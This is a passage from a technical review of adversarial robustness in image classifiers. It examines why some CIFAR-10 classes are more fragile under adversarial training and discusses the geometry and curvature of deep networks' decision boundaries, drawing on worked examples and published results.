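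Xu and colleagues dismiss the concern about wrong labels because, they say, CIFAR-100 has few or none, but they give no count. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the concern matters. When they gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images in CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at the end of adversarial training fell only from 46.1% to 45.7%. Removing the images raised it to 48.8%. For robustness, the original labels were hardly better than random ones. Many of them may have been wrong to begin with, or correct labels on such unusual images may do little to improve robustness. Checking the labels of the hardest images by hand and repeating the experiment with only the correctly labeled ones would help to decide between these explanations.

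### Are atypical examples concentrated in the fragile classes?

In CIFAR-10, the hard images are spread very unevenly across the classes. Lee and colleagues used this to divide the ten classes into an easy half (airplane, automobile, horse, ship and truck) and a hard half (bird, cat, deer, dog and frog). The hard half includes cat and dog, which scored lowest in every CIFAR-10 model that Shah and colleagues measured.

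| Adversarial training | Robust accuracy, easy classes | Robust accuracy, hard classes | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 67.6% | 36.0% | 31.6 |
| Labels softened by difficulty | 68.7% | 39.4% | 29.2 |

Softening the labels of hard images helped the hard classes more than the easy ones, but closed less than a tenth of the gap between them. Either softening labels removes little of the harm that hard images do, or most of the gap has other causes.

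The overlap between hard images and weak classes doesn't show which causes the other. If cats and dogs look alike, a network will often confuse them during training, and many of their images will count as hard for that reason alone. Memorisation scores have a similar problem, because a network will have difficulty labelling a cat that resembles a dog unless that image was in its training set.

Judging by Xu and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-100, differences in the share of atypical images could explain a large gap in robust error between classes but only a modest gap in boundary distance. Suppose that typical images are equally robust in every class, and so are atypical images, at the levels they measured at the most robust stage. If one class has 20% atypical images and another has 60%, their robust accuracies would be 49% and 28%. Among correctly classified images, however, 62% would withstand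 the attack in the first class and 52% in the second. This difference is smaller because the network gets most atypical images wrong even without an attack, so they make up only a small part of the correctly classified images. Comparing only the typical images of each class would show how much of the gap remains.

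## Why are some classes fragile when all have the same number of examples?

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs in each of its ten classes, so class size can't explain why some fare worse than others. *To be Robust or to be Fair*, by Xu and colleagues, compares the same version of ResNet-18 trained with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training raised the clean error from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. The robust error afterwards, for changes of up to 8 of 255 levels per pixel value, was 82.7% for cats and 34.3% for cars.

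The figures for all ten classes also show what share of correctly classified images withstood the attack:

| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | Correct images that withstood the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 27% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% | 32% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% | 41% |
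| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 46% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% | 55% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% | 59% |
| Plane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% | 62% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 63% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% | 64% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 70% |

Cats are fragile in the strict sense, since the attack reversed almost three quarters of the correct predictions for cats and less than a third of those for cars. But classes that are harder to classify aren't always more fragile. The network misclassified more unaltered dogs than deer, but the deer it classified correctly were easier to attack.

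Xu and colleagues found the same pattern with a larger network, with attacks of limited Euclidean length, and with randomized smoothing. They also found it in photographs of house numbers, although that dataset has unequal class sizes. According to Shah and colleagues, Benz and colleagues first documented the pattern, finding robust accuracies that differed by more than 30 percentage points between classes.

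The larger gap in clean error might just reflect lower overall accuracy. Adversarial training multiplied the average clean error by 2.8, from 5.8% to 16.2%. If every class's error had grown by that factor, cats would have reached 31.7% and cars 5.1%, a gap of 26.7 points, compared with the actual gap of 28.7 points. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and respond with a theoretical model in which the gap grows even though the average error hardly changes.

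### One wide class and one narrow class

In their model, one class is more spread out than the other. In a version with a single input number, suppose the values of the narrow class follow a bell curve centred at −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of the wide class follow one centred at +1 with a standard deviation of 2. Both classes have the same number of examples, and the classifier predicts the wide class for every value above a threshold t.

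The average error is lowest where the two curves are equally high. For centres at −m and +m, this means

e^(−(t+m)²/2) = ½ × e^(−(t−m)²/8)

The factor ½ appears because a curve that is twice as wide must be half as high to enclose the same area. Taking logarithms and multiplying by 8 gives

3t² + 10mt + 3m² = 8 ln 2

and the solution between the two centres is

t = [4√(m² + 1.5 ln 2) − 5m] / 3

With m = 1, the best threshold is 0.24. If an attacker can shift every value by up to 0.25 towards the other class, the centres effectively move to −0.75 and +0.75, as in the earlier example with a common and a rare class. The best threshold is then 0.44, the value for m = 0.75.

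| Threshold chosen for | Clean error, narrow / wide | Robust error, narrow / wide | Mean boundary distance, narrow / wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs (0.24) | 10.8% / 35.2% | 16.2% / 39.9% | 1.45 / 1.91 |
| Attacked inputs (0.44) | 7.5% / 38.9% | 11.7% / 43.8% | 1.59 / 1.82 |

The wide class loses more accuracy because its curve is flatter. At the first threshold, both curves have a height of 0.185. When the attack moves them towards each other, the narrow curve rises to 0.245 at that point and the wide one only to 0.193. More narrow inputs than wide ones now lie near the threshold, so moving it to the right corrects more errors than it causes, until it reaches 0.44, where the heights match again.

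Adversarial training achieves very little in this example except to move errors from one class to the other. The average robust error falls from 28.0% to 27.8%, and the wide class ends up less robust than after ordinary training. The average clean error rises only from 23.0% to 23.2%, while the gap between the classes grows from 24 to 31 percentage points. (A threshold of −1/3 would give both classes a clean error of 25.2%.)

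Xu and colleagues prove the result for any number of dimensions and any difference in spread. The best flat boundary against an attack has the same formula as the ordinary one, except that the attack budget is subtracted from the centres' distance from the origin. This subtraction always moves the boundary towards the wide class.

Greater spread explains errors better than it explains fragility. In the table, correctly classified inputs of the wide class are farther from the boundary on average than those of the narrow class, because many of them lie far out on the correct side. The wide class is more vulnerable only to small changes. After adversarial training, 8.0% of its correctly classified inputs lie within 0.25 of the boundary, compared with 4.6% for the narrow class. This difference is much smaller than the one between cats and cars.

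### What the model assumes

The proof assumes that the two classes are equally common and that each is spread equally in every direction. It also assumes a linear classifier derived from the exact distributions of both classes, so it doesn't cover any harm from having too few examples.

A flat boundary is a serious restriction when classes differ in spread. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR image, inputs with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction lie about 55 units from their class's centre, and those with a standard deviation of 2 lie about 111 units from theirs. A spherical boundary around the narrow class would therefore separate the two classes almost perfectly. Xu and colleagues did get similar results with a small nonlinear network on simulated data, but those data had only two dimensions, where an input's distance from the centre is a much weaker guide to its class.

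In the model, adversarial training also lowers the clean error of the easier class, but in CIFAR-10 it raised the clean error of every class. To account for this, Xu and colleagues add many weak features to the model. Each carries a little information, which the attack can reverse.

Suppose the example has 300 further input numbers, centred at −0.1 for the narrow class and +0.1 for the wide one, with the same standard deviations as before. An ordinary linear classifier combines them with the original number and does as well as if the original centres were at −2 and +2, because √(1 + 300 × 0.1²) = 2. Its clean errors are 4.8% on the narrow class and 12.1% on the wide one. If an attacker can shift every number by 0.25, the added numbers hurt more than they help, so the best robust classifier ignores them and uses only the original number. Its clean errors are 7.5% and 38.9%, as in the original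 example.

The clean error rises by 2.7 percentage points for the narrow class and by 26.8 for the wide one. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it rose by 4.3 points for cars and 23.5 for cats. The close match depends on the number of weak features chosen here, but the example shows how a network can lose accuracy on every class and far more on one of them.

### Classes with close neighbours

A class may also be difficult because it resembles others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, a paper named after its method, Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial training, argue that this matters more than spread. They use nearly the same model as Xu and colleagues but vary the distance between the two classes. Their theorem shows that as the classes move apart, the error of the wide class falls and so does the gap between the classes. This holds for ordinary and for adversarial training. In the one-dimensional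 example, again with shifts of up to 0.25, the errors are:

| Distance between centres | Clean error after ordinary training, narrow / wide | Robust error after adversarial training, narrow / wide |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.8% / 35.2% | 11.7% / 43.8% |
| 4 | 4.8% / 12.1% | 6.3% / 16.3% |
| 6 | 1.3% / 3.0% | 1.9% / 4.4% |

In this model, an attack has exactly the same effect as moving the classes closer together, because both change the threshold formula only by reducing m. Adversarial training therefore widens the gap most for classes that are already close, by about 8 percentage points in the first row and less than 1 in the last. Lee and colleagues also prove this, with the added assumption that the classes are far apart relative to their spread.

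The theorem holds only when one class is wider than the other. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) give the best linear classifier for two classes with the same spread. Its constant term is half the logarithm of the ratio of the class sizes, with or without an attack. For classes of equal size the constant is zero, so the boundary stays halfway between them and both have the same error. The distance between two classes is the same for both, so closeness alone can't put one of them at a disadvantage.

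With three classes it can. Suppose that three equally common classes have a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −3, 0 and 2. The best boundaries lie halfway between neighbours, at −1.5 and 1, and adversarial training doesn't move them:

| Centre of the class | Clean error | Robust error, shifts up to 0.25 | Mean boundary distance, correctly classified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 6.7% | 10.6% | 1.64 |
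| 0 | 22.5% | 33.2% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 22.7% | 1.29 |

The middle class is fragile in the strict sense, although it has the same size and spread as the others. It has a boundary on both sides, so even its correctly classified inputs can't be far from one. Crowding is therefore a more natural explanation of short boundary distances than spread, which gave the harder class longer distances on average.

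### Changing a class's neighbours

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of neighbouring classes by training networks on only five CIFAR-10 classes at a time. One network was trained to classify cats, horses, deer, dogs and birds, and the other to classify cats, planes, ships, trucks and cars. Both used adversarial training and the same cat photographs. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes when grouped with other animals and the highest when grouped with vehicles.

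This is good evidence that closeness matters, because the number and variety of cat photographs were the same across the tasks. But the test measured only robust accuracy, so it doesn't show how much closer to the boundary the correctly classified cats were.

Lee and colleagues also tested how well networks could distinguish birds from just one other class, using deer, horses and trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. As the theorem predicts, accuracy on birds rose with distance, and the accuracy gap between birds and the other class shrank. But birds were the harder class in all three tasks. Distance can't explain the remaining gap, because two classes are equally far from each other. Birds may be more varied than the other classes, or their photographs may be harder to classify for some other reason.

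Lee and colleagues then compared all ten classes. In adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy was lower for classes whose average features were closer to those of other classes. Robust accuracy had no apparent correlation with feature variance within a class, which is evidence against Xu and colleagues' explanation.

That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with the cats. Lee and colleagues measured distance and variance in the second-to-last layer of the network whose accuracy they wanted to explain. A network that can't distinguish cats from dogs will tend to give them similar features, so a short distance could result from poor accuracy rather than cause it. The variance of the features also may not reflect the variety of the photographs, because training pulls the features of each class together. Ten classes are also too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

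The errors also suggest that close neighbours make a class fragile. Under attack, networks in Lee and colleagues' tests mistook cats mainly for similar classes such as dogs, and rarely for the easy classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) places cats close to dogs, birds and deer and far from cars and trucks, and reports that networks confuse similar classes more often. It notes that an attacker who only wants a wrong answer will choose whichever class is easiest to reach. In long-tailed data, by contrast, networks often mistake attacked images from small classes for members of large ones.

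Both explanations assume that the classes overlap, at least after an attacker has moved the inputs. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues cite 2020 findings by Yang and colleagues that the classes in standard image datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If so, some boundary would leave every class with almost no robust error, and the data would not force a gap in robustness between classes. The overlap would then exist only in the features that networks learn from limited examples, and better training or more data could reduce it.

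### Larger training perturbations

If adversarial training favours the easier classes, training against stronger attacks should favour them more. Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, tested this by training networks with budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16 levels per pixel value. They then attacked every network with changes of up to 16 levels. The robust accuracies of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 were:

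| Training budget | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | All ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 levels | 12.0% | 17.5% | 39.9% | 34.2% | 28.9% |
| 8 levels | 10.9% | 16.7% | 49.6% | 53.5% | 37.7% |
| 12 levels | 8.9% | 13.7% | 50.4% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| 16 levels | 7.8% | 13.7% | 51.4% | 62.4% | 41.3% |

Stronger training helped on average but made cats and deer less robust. The gap between ships and cats grew from 22 to 55 percentage points.

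The model with one wide and one narrow class behaves the same way. Against an attacker who can shift values by 0.5, the average robust error falls slightly, from 33.9% with a threshold chosen for no shift to 33.1% with one chosen for a shift of 0.25 and 32.7% with one chosen for 0.5. Across the same three thresholds, the narrow class's error falls from 23.0% to 17.4% and 11.9%, but the wide class's error rises from 44.8% to 48.8% and 53.6%.

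The attack in the table is weak because it takes only a single step. Ma and colleagues also used projected gradient descent with 20 steps. Against this attack, the ResNet-50 with the smallest training budget had an average robust accuracy of only 3.3%, with a standard deviation between classes of 2.6 percentage points. With the largest budget, the average was 23.9% and the standard deviation was 12.4 points. The standard deviation grew in absolute terms but fell from 79% of the average to 52%. Part of the absolute increase was unavoidable once the average rose, because classes cannot differ much in robust accuracy when nearly every attack succeeds.

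The falling accuracy for cats is better evidence of harm than the growing variance, because a general improvement can't explain a fall. Ma and colleagues give no error bars, but CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so each figure for cats has a sampling error of about one percentage point. A steady fall from 12.0% to 7.8% is unlikely to be chance, although networks trained from different random starts could vary more than that.

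Ma and colleagues also prove that the variance between two classes grows with the training budget in a linear model. For classes with the same spread, they find that one class is worse off because of a positive constant K. Comparing their formula with the standard one shows that K corresponds to the logarithm of the ratio of the class sizes multiplied by the number of dimensions, so it is positive only if one class is more common than the other. This part of the theory therefore doesn't apply to balanced data such as CIFAR-10, and it is consistent with the result that the boundary stays halfway between equally common classes with the same spread.

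### Features that several classes share

Resembling other classes may have advantages too. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, distinguish features specific to one class from those that several classes share. Cars and trucks both have wheels, for example, which can help a network tell a car from a cat but not from a truck.

A network's reliance on shared features can be measured from its last layer. Multiplying each feature by its weight for the correct class gives the amount that feature adds to the class's logit. Averaging these contributions over each class's attacked test images gives one list of numbers per class. The network's score is the sum of all positive cosine similarities between the lists of different classes. With ten classes and each pair counted in both directions, the score can be at most 90.

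During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the score rose to 25.6 at epoch 108, when robust accuracy on test images peaked at 47.8%. By epoch 200, the score had fallen to 9.0 and robust accuracy on test images to 42.5%, although robust accuracy on training images kept improving. The score also fell late in training on other datasets and with a different type of network.

Wei and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss function. A shared feature raises the logits of all the classes that have it, including the incorrect ones. Early in training, when the loss is high, using such a feature still lowers it. Later, the network can reduce the loss further only by relying more on class-specific features, even if these work less well on new images.

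Wei and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of three classes, in which each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Suppose every feature, when present, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and is 0 otherwise. An attacker can change each feature by up to 0.25. If the classifier uses only the class-specific features, the correct class scores higher than a given rival in 84% of cases under attack. Giving equal weight to the shared features raises this to 92%, because the feature that the correct class shares with the third class also helps to distinguish it from the rival. Nevertheless, they prove that adversarial training drops the shared features completely once the attacker can change each feature by more than a certain amount.

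It isn't clear what this means for differences between classes. Wei and colleagues relate their score to average robust accuracy, and their three-class model treats all classes alike, so it implies no gap between them. Cats share many features with other animals, and a network that lost those features would more easily mistake cats for vehicles. But Lee and colleagues found that networks mostly mistake cats for other animals, and the features cats share with those animals can't prevent that. A network that relies more on class-specific features might even separate cats from dogs better.

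Training labels may connect the loss of shared features to the imbalance between classes. In Wei and colleagues' tests, networks kept more of the shared features when they learned from another network's output probabilities instead of fixed labels. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) reports that enhanced labels reduced the imbalance between classes by 5.73%.

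### Why a test at one size can miss the gap

Xu and colleagues describe the differences between classes as negligible after ordinary training and attribute the large gaps to adversarial training. But measurements of boundary distance, such as those in Nanda and colleagues' audit, show differences between classes in networks with only ordinary training.

The two findings don't conflict. The ordinary network's robust error of 100% in every class shows only that all images were within 8 levels of the boundary, not how far within that limit they were. Suppose that the boundary distances of correctly classified images are spread evenly between 0 and 1 level for cats, and between 0 and 3 levels for cars. Cars are then three times as far from the boundary on average, but whether a test detects this depends on its budget:

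| Budget, levels per pixel value | Successful attacks on cats | Successful attacks on cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 17% |
| 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from many images, so an attack with a budget of 8 levels no longer succeeds on all of them. The test can then detect differences in robustness between classes, including any that existed before adversarial training. Xu and colleagues' robust errors therefore show that adversarial training protected cars much better than cats, but they don't show that the classes were equally robust beforehand.

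Errors on clean images suggest that the classes already differed before adversarial training. After ordinary training, the network misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars. To find out how much adversarial training adds to the difference in boundary distance, one would have to estimate each image's distance to the boundary in both networks with an attack such as DeepFool.

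## How complicated are the boundaries of deep networks near real inputs?

Most of the examples so far had a flat boundary or a single threshold. The boundary of a deep network can bend, so its shape might also make a class fragile. Researchers disagree about whether these boundaries are simple or complex, partly because they measure different properties.

### Curvature, near directions, regions and examples

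Curvature measures how fast the boundary bends away from a flat surface. If the boundary follows a circle of radius R in some direction, its curvature in that direction is 1/R. A flat surface has a curvature of 0. In d dimensions, a boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures, each in a direction perpendicular to the others. A saddle, for example, bends up from front to back and down from side to side.

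One can also count the directions in which the boundary is near an input. Two inputs can be equally far from the boundary even if a small step changes the prediction in only one direction from the first input and in hundreds from the second.

Many networks are exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions, and this number can grow exponentially with the number of layers. But neighbouring linear regions often give the same prediction, so this count doesn't measure how many separate regions each class has. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) asked whether all inputs of one predicted class lie in a single connected region. They took pairs of images that CaffeNet assigned to the same ImageNet class and looked for a path between them that never left the class. If the straight line crossed into another class, their algorithm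 moved its midpoint back into the original class and repeated the procedure on each half.

They found a path for all 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs, for 1,000 pairs in which one photograph belonged to the predicted class only because of an adversarial perturbation, and for 1,000 pairs with altered noise in place of that photograph. Each class therefore seems to occupy one large region, although this search could miss a small pocket around an unusual training example. The regions are not simple in shape. A random mixture of two images from a region stayed inside it about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

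Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, define a boundary's complexity by how much of the training data is needed to reproduce it. Let η be the share of the training set that is kept, choosing the most useful examples. Let ε be the share of new inputs on which a network trained on that subset disagrees with one trained on the full set. With ten classes, ε is 90% when η is zero. The faster ε falls as η grows, the simpler the boundary. At η = 100%, ε is the disagreement between two training runs on the same data.

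Lei and colleagues consider curvature a poor measure of complexity because a boundary bends when the task is hard, and the bending doesn't itself cause poor accuracy. This objection matters less for robustness, since an image near the boundary is vulnerable to small changes whatever made the boundary bend. Lei and colleagues also consider curvature impractical to measure in so many dimensions, but that objection is weaker now that other researchers have computed it for trained networks.

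To estimate disagreement between training runs, they compared predictions on 100,000 synthetic images that resemble the dataset. This measure reveals little about boundary distance, because two networks can agree on every such image even if one network's boundary lies ten times closer to the images than the other's.

A flat boundary can still depend on many examples. In Lyu and colleagues' simulation, the boundary was perfectly flat, but by their equations about 24% of the training examples lay exactly at the minimum margin, and these examples determine the boundary's position.

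### How bending changes the distance

The first-order distance formula, margin divided by slope, assumes that the margin falls at a constant rate. Suppose an input has a logit margin of 1, which at first falls by 2 per unit of distance r:

| Margin along the path | Distance at which it reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 1 − 2r (constant rate) | 0.50 |
| 1 − 2r − 2r² (falls faster and faster) | 0.37 |
| 1 − 2r + 0.5r² (levels off) | 0.59 |

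The formula gives 0.5 in all three cases, so it could rank two groups of inputs in the wrong order if the margin bends differently around them.

This is curvature of the margin, and the boundary itself may still be flat. If the margin varies along only one direction in input space, the boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to that direction, no matter how the margin changes along it.

The curvature of the boundary determines how far away it is in directions other than the shortest one. Suppose the nearest point on the boundary is 1 unit away. The boundary could be flat, or it could follow a sphere of radius 2 that bends either around the input or away from it:

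| Angle from the shortest direction | Boundary bends around the input | Flat boundary | Boundary bends away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| 60° | 1.30 | 2.00 | never reached |

The shortest distance to the boundary is the same in all three columns, but the number of directions in which the boundary is nearly that close differs. This pattern depends only on the curvature multiplied by the distance. For example, a boundary 0.1 away that follows a sphere of radius 0.2 would give the same table with every distance divided by ten.

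### Why random changes must be so much longer

If a flat boundary lies at distance D, random noise typically has to be about D√d long to reach it, as in the comparison with corrupted photographs of faces. This is because random noise spreads its length over all d dimensions, so its component towards the boundary is typically only 1/√d of the total. For a CIFAR image, √d is about 55, so the noise typically has to be about 55 times as long as D. This factor varies widely with the direction of the noise, and for half of all random directions it is more than 82.

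Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this rule to attackers who receive m random directions and may combine them as they like. The shortest change that works is then about

D × √(d/m)

When m = 1, this is the rule for random noise, and when m = d, it is the boundary distance. An attacker with access to 1% of the dimensions needs a change about ten times as long as the shortest one, but this longer change may still be too faint to notice.

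*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that the success of real attacks depends on the number of available dimensions as a simple linear model predicts. One of its tests restricted attacks on an ImageNet network to randomly chosen pixel values. The factor by which the attacker's budget must grow depends on how one measures the size of a change. If the budget limits the largest change to any one value, the factor is d/m instead of √(d/m), where d is the total number of values and m is the number the attacker can alter. An attacker who can alter only 1% of the values then needs about 100 times the budget.

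Fawzi and colleagues also proved their 2016 rule for curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is very small. For a random direction and a CIFAR image, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times its distance from the image, so a boundary 0.1 away needs a radius of over 1,500. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the cube that contains every possible CIFAR image has a diagonal of 55, so the theorem covers only boundaries that are practically flat.

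Such slight bending can matter because a random change moves the image almost parallel to the boundary, and the effect of curvature grows with the square of that parallel movement. If the boundary is flat and 0.1 away, a typical random change must reach a length of 5.5 to cross it. If the boundary bends around the image with a radius of 100, a change in the same direction crosses it at 3.0. If the boundary bends away from the image with that radius, the change never crosses it.

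A random change mixes all directions, so its effect depends on the boundary's average curvature across them. The boundary can bend strongly around the image in some directions and away from it in others, and these bends can cancel out in the average. Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates matched trained networks very accurately, even though their proof requires the boundary to be nearly flat. This suggests that the average curvature is small, but it doesn't rule out strong curvature in a few directions.

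### Directions in which the data don't vary

A flat boundary can still lie close to the data. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasise that images vary along far fewer dimensions than they have pixel values, so many directions lead away from the data.

Suppose each input has two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second, x₂, is always 0. The classifier f = x₁ gets every example right, and its boundary is at distance 1 from each of them. The classifier f = x₁ + 10x₂ also gets every example right, but its boundary is only 1/√101, or about 0.1, away. The large weight on x₂ causes no errors on these examples because x₂ is always 0.

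In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how much of image space a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90%. They then estimated how many dimensions these images spread over, using the participation ratio, which is highest when the images vary equally in every direction. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78%, the images spread over about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class.

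Some researchers conclude that each class region has nearly as many dimensions as image space itself, so every image lies close to every class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional class regions had higher robust accuracy, and images lay farther from the class regions in those networks.

However, this sampling method makes a high dimension likely whenever the class regions lie close to noise. Pure noise spreads over all 3,072 dimensions, so if a short adjustment reaches a class region, the adjusted images keep almost all of that spread. The high dimension may therefore be partly a result of the regions' closeness to noise rather than its cause.

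A simplified model in the same paper also explains only part of why boundaries lie so close to real inputs. It treats a class region as an ellipsoid and computes the distance to it from a random point. Raising the ellipsoid's dimension to the maximum lowers that distance from about 22 to about 7 (from about 500 to about 50 when squared), but in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the nearest boundary is typically only about 0.1 from a photograph. The comparison is rough, because the model gives the distance to one particular class, while a photograph can be near any of several.

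### Early measurements of curvature

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) found in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* that depth alone can make a decision boundary bend strongly. They studied wide networks with random weights. If the weights are large enough, each layer pushes nearby inputs further apart. They placed a flat boundary in the last layer and computed the shape of the corresponding boundary in input space. Some of its principal curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers.

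These networks were untrained, so the result shows what depth makes possible but not what a network learns from photographs. In 2017, Fawzi and colleagues studied the learned boundaries of two small convolutional networks, LeNet and NiN. They computed the principal curvatures at the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and strongly curved in a few.

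Many of the strongly curved directions were the same for different images. Fawzi and colleagues identified 200 such directions from 100 training images and found that the boundary was also unusually curved along the leading ones near images they had not used. They then measured how much of a change lies within these 200 directions:

| Kind of change | Share of its length within the 200 directions, LeNet | NiN |
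|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Squaring these shares makes them comparable with the fraction of dimensions involved. The 200 directions are 6.5% of the total and, as expected, contain about 6% of the squared length of random noise. They contain 41% of the squared length of adversarial perturbations for LeNet, but only 1% of the squared length of differences between images. The network is therefore most sensitive in directions along which real images differ little, which fits the two-number example.

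### Fifty directions around each image

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) examined many directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They used a ResNet-50 and a much larger WideResNet-70-16, each in an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version. The networks classified all 100 images correctly. For the ResNet-50, the adversarial training allowed changes to the images with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5.

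For each image, they searched for the shortest change that alters the prediction. They then repeated the search to find up to 50 such changes, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. They kept every altered image within the valid range of pixel values. Many earlier methods instead cut off values outside the range after choosing the directions, which changes the angles between them. Paiton and colleagues checked two such methods on 100 MNIST images and found that no two directions were still exactly at right angles.

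They report accuracies for changes of several lengths along the first ten directions. Dividing by clean accuracy gives the number of images, out of 100, that kept their label. For the ResNet-50 these were:

| Length of the change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
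| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

A change of length 0.1, spread evenly over all pixel values, would alter each by less than half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. After ordinary training, a change of that length was enough to reach the decision boundary in the nearest direction for almost half of the images. Even in the tenth direction, a length of 0.25 was enough for 89 of them.

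Interpolating between the rows gives a median distance to the boundary of about 0.11 in the first direction and 0.17 in the tenth after ordinary training, and about 0.84 and 1.5 after adversarial training. Adversarial training moved the boundary seven to nine times farther away, but the ratio of the tenth distance to the first changed little, from about 1.6 to 1.8.

The distances kept growing slowly up to the fiftieth direction, with the largest increases among the first few. The changes generally remained hard to see through all 50 directions with ordinary training, but became visible at around the twentieth with adversarial training.

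### Do fifty near directions require a curved boundary?

If the boundary were a single flat surface at distance D, the distances d₁, d₂ and so on along directions at right angles to each other would have to satisfy

D²/d₁² + D²/d₂² + … ≤ 1

An exact search would find the shortest direction first, with d₁ = D. That direction would account for the whole sum, so every further direction would run parallel to the surface and never reach it. Each CIFAR-10 image has nine rival classes, so if the boundary with each were flat, the search would find at most nine directions, but Paiton and colleagues found 50 for every image.

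Like DeepFool, however, their search is greedy and gives only upper bounds. Ten directions at a distance of 0.25 would be compatible with a single flat surface 0.08 away, not far below the median they found for the first direction. So the first ten directions alone don't prove that the boundary bends.

To see what happens between the 50 directions, they also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random mixtures of them for each image. The boundary was usually not much farther away along the mixtures than along the directions themselves, but for some images it was much farther. On average, the distance grew smoothly as they included more directions.

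These averages leave out many mixtures because Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points within the valid pixel range. For some numbers of directions, as few as 40% of the mixtures had such a point after ordinary training, and as few as 60% after adversarial training. Some of the omitted boundary points may have been far away, and leaving them out would make the boundary look closer than it is. Others may have been close but out of range because a pixel was already fully black or white. The distances along the separate directions don't have this problem.

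### Which way the boundary bends

Paiton and colleagues measured curvature directly for 50 of the images, at the boundary points in the first ten directions. For these measurements they used networks with a smooth activation function, because ReLU networks consist of flat pieces, which have no curvature. In their convention, positive curvature means the boundary bends around the input, and negative curvature means it bends away.

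Every boundary point had both positive and negative curvatures. In the network with ordinary training, the average curvature tended to be negative. This would help explain why such networks tolerate random noise, since a random change is less likely to reach a boundary that bends away on average. The boundary bent more sharply in the directions the search had found than in random ones, and more sharply at these boundary points than at points on the boundary between two test images.

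Fawzi and colleagues also reported a bias towards negative curvature in 2017, but they may have meant the opposite shape. Their formula uses the score of one class minus that of its neighbour. If the first class is the image's own, a boundary that bends around the image has negative curvature. Geometry gives some reason to expect the shape that Paiton and colleagues describe. At the point nearest the image, a boundary that bends away can have any radius of curvature, but one that bends around the image can't have a radius smaller than its distance from the image, or it would come closer somewhere else.

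Paiton and colleagues argue that several earlier studies used incorrect curvature formulas. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1 divided by the radius. The formula from Poole and colleagues was always off by the true curvature divided by the number of dimensions. One extra zero among otherwise correct values would produce exactly this error. In thousands of dimensions, an extra zero has little effect, so the test gives no reason to doubt that curvature grows with depth in random networks.

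A formula from a 2019 thesis by Moosavi-Dezfooli did much worse, with errors far larger than the true values on some spheres. Fawzi and colleagues published the same formula in 2017. It is correct if the gradient in one of its terms has length 1. They describe that term as a projection, which is true only when the gradient has length 1, so they may have rescaled the gradient in their computation but omitted this step from the notation.

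### What adversarial training changes

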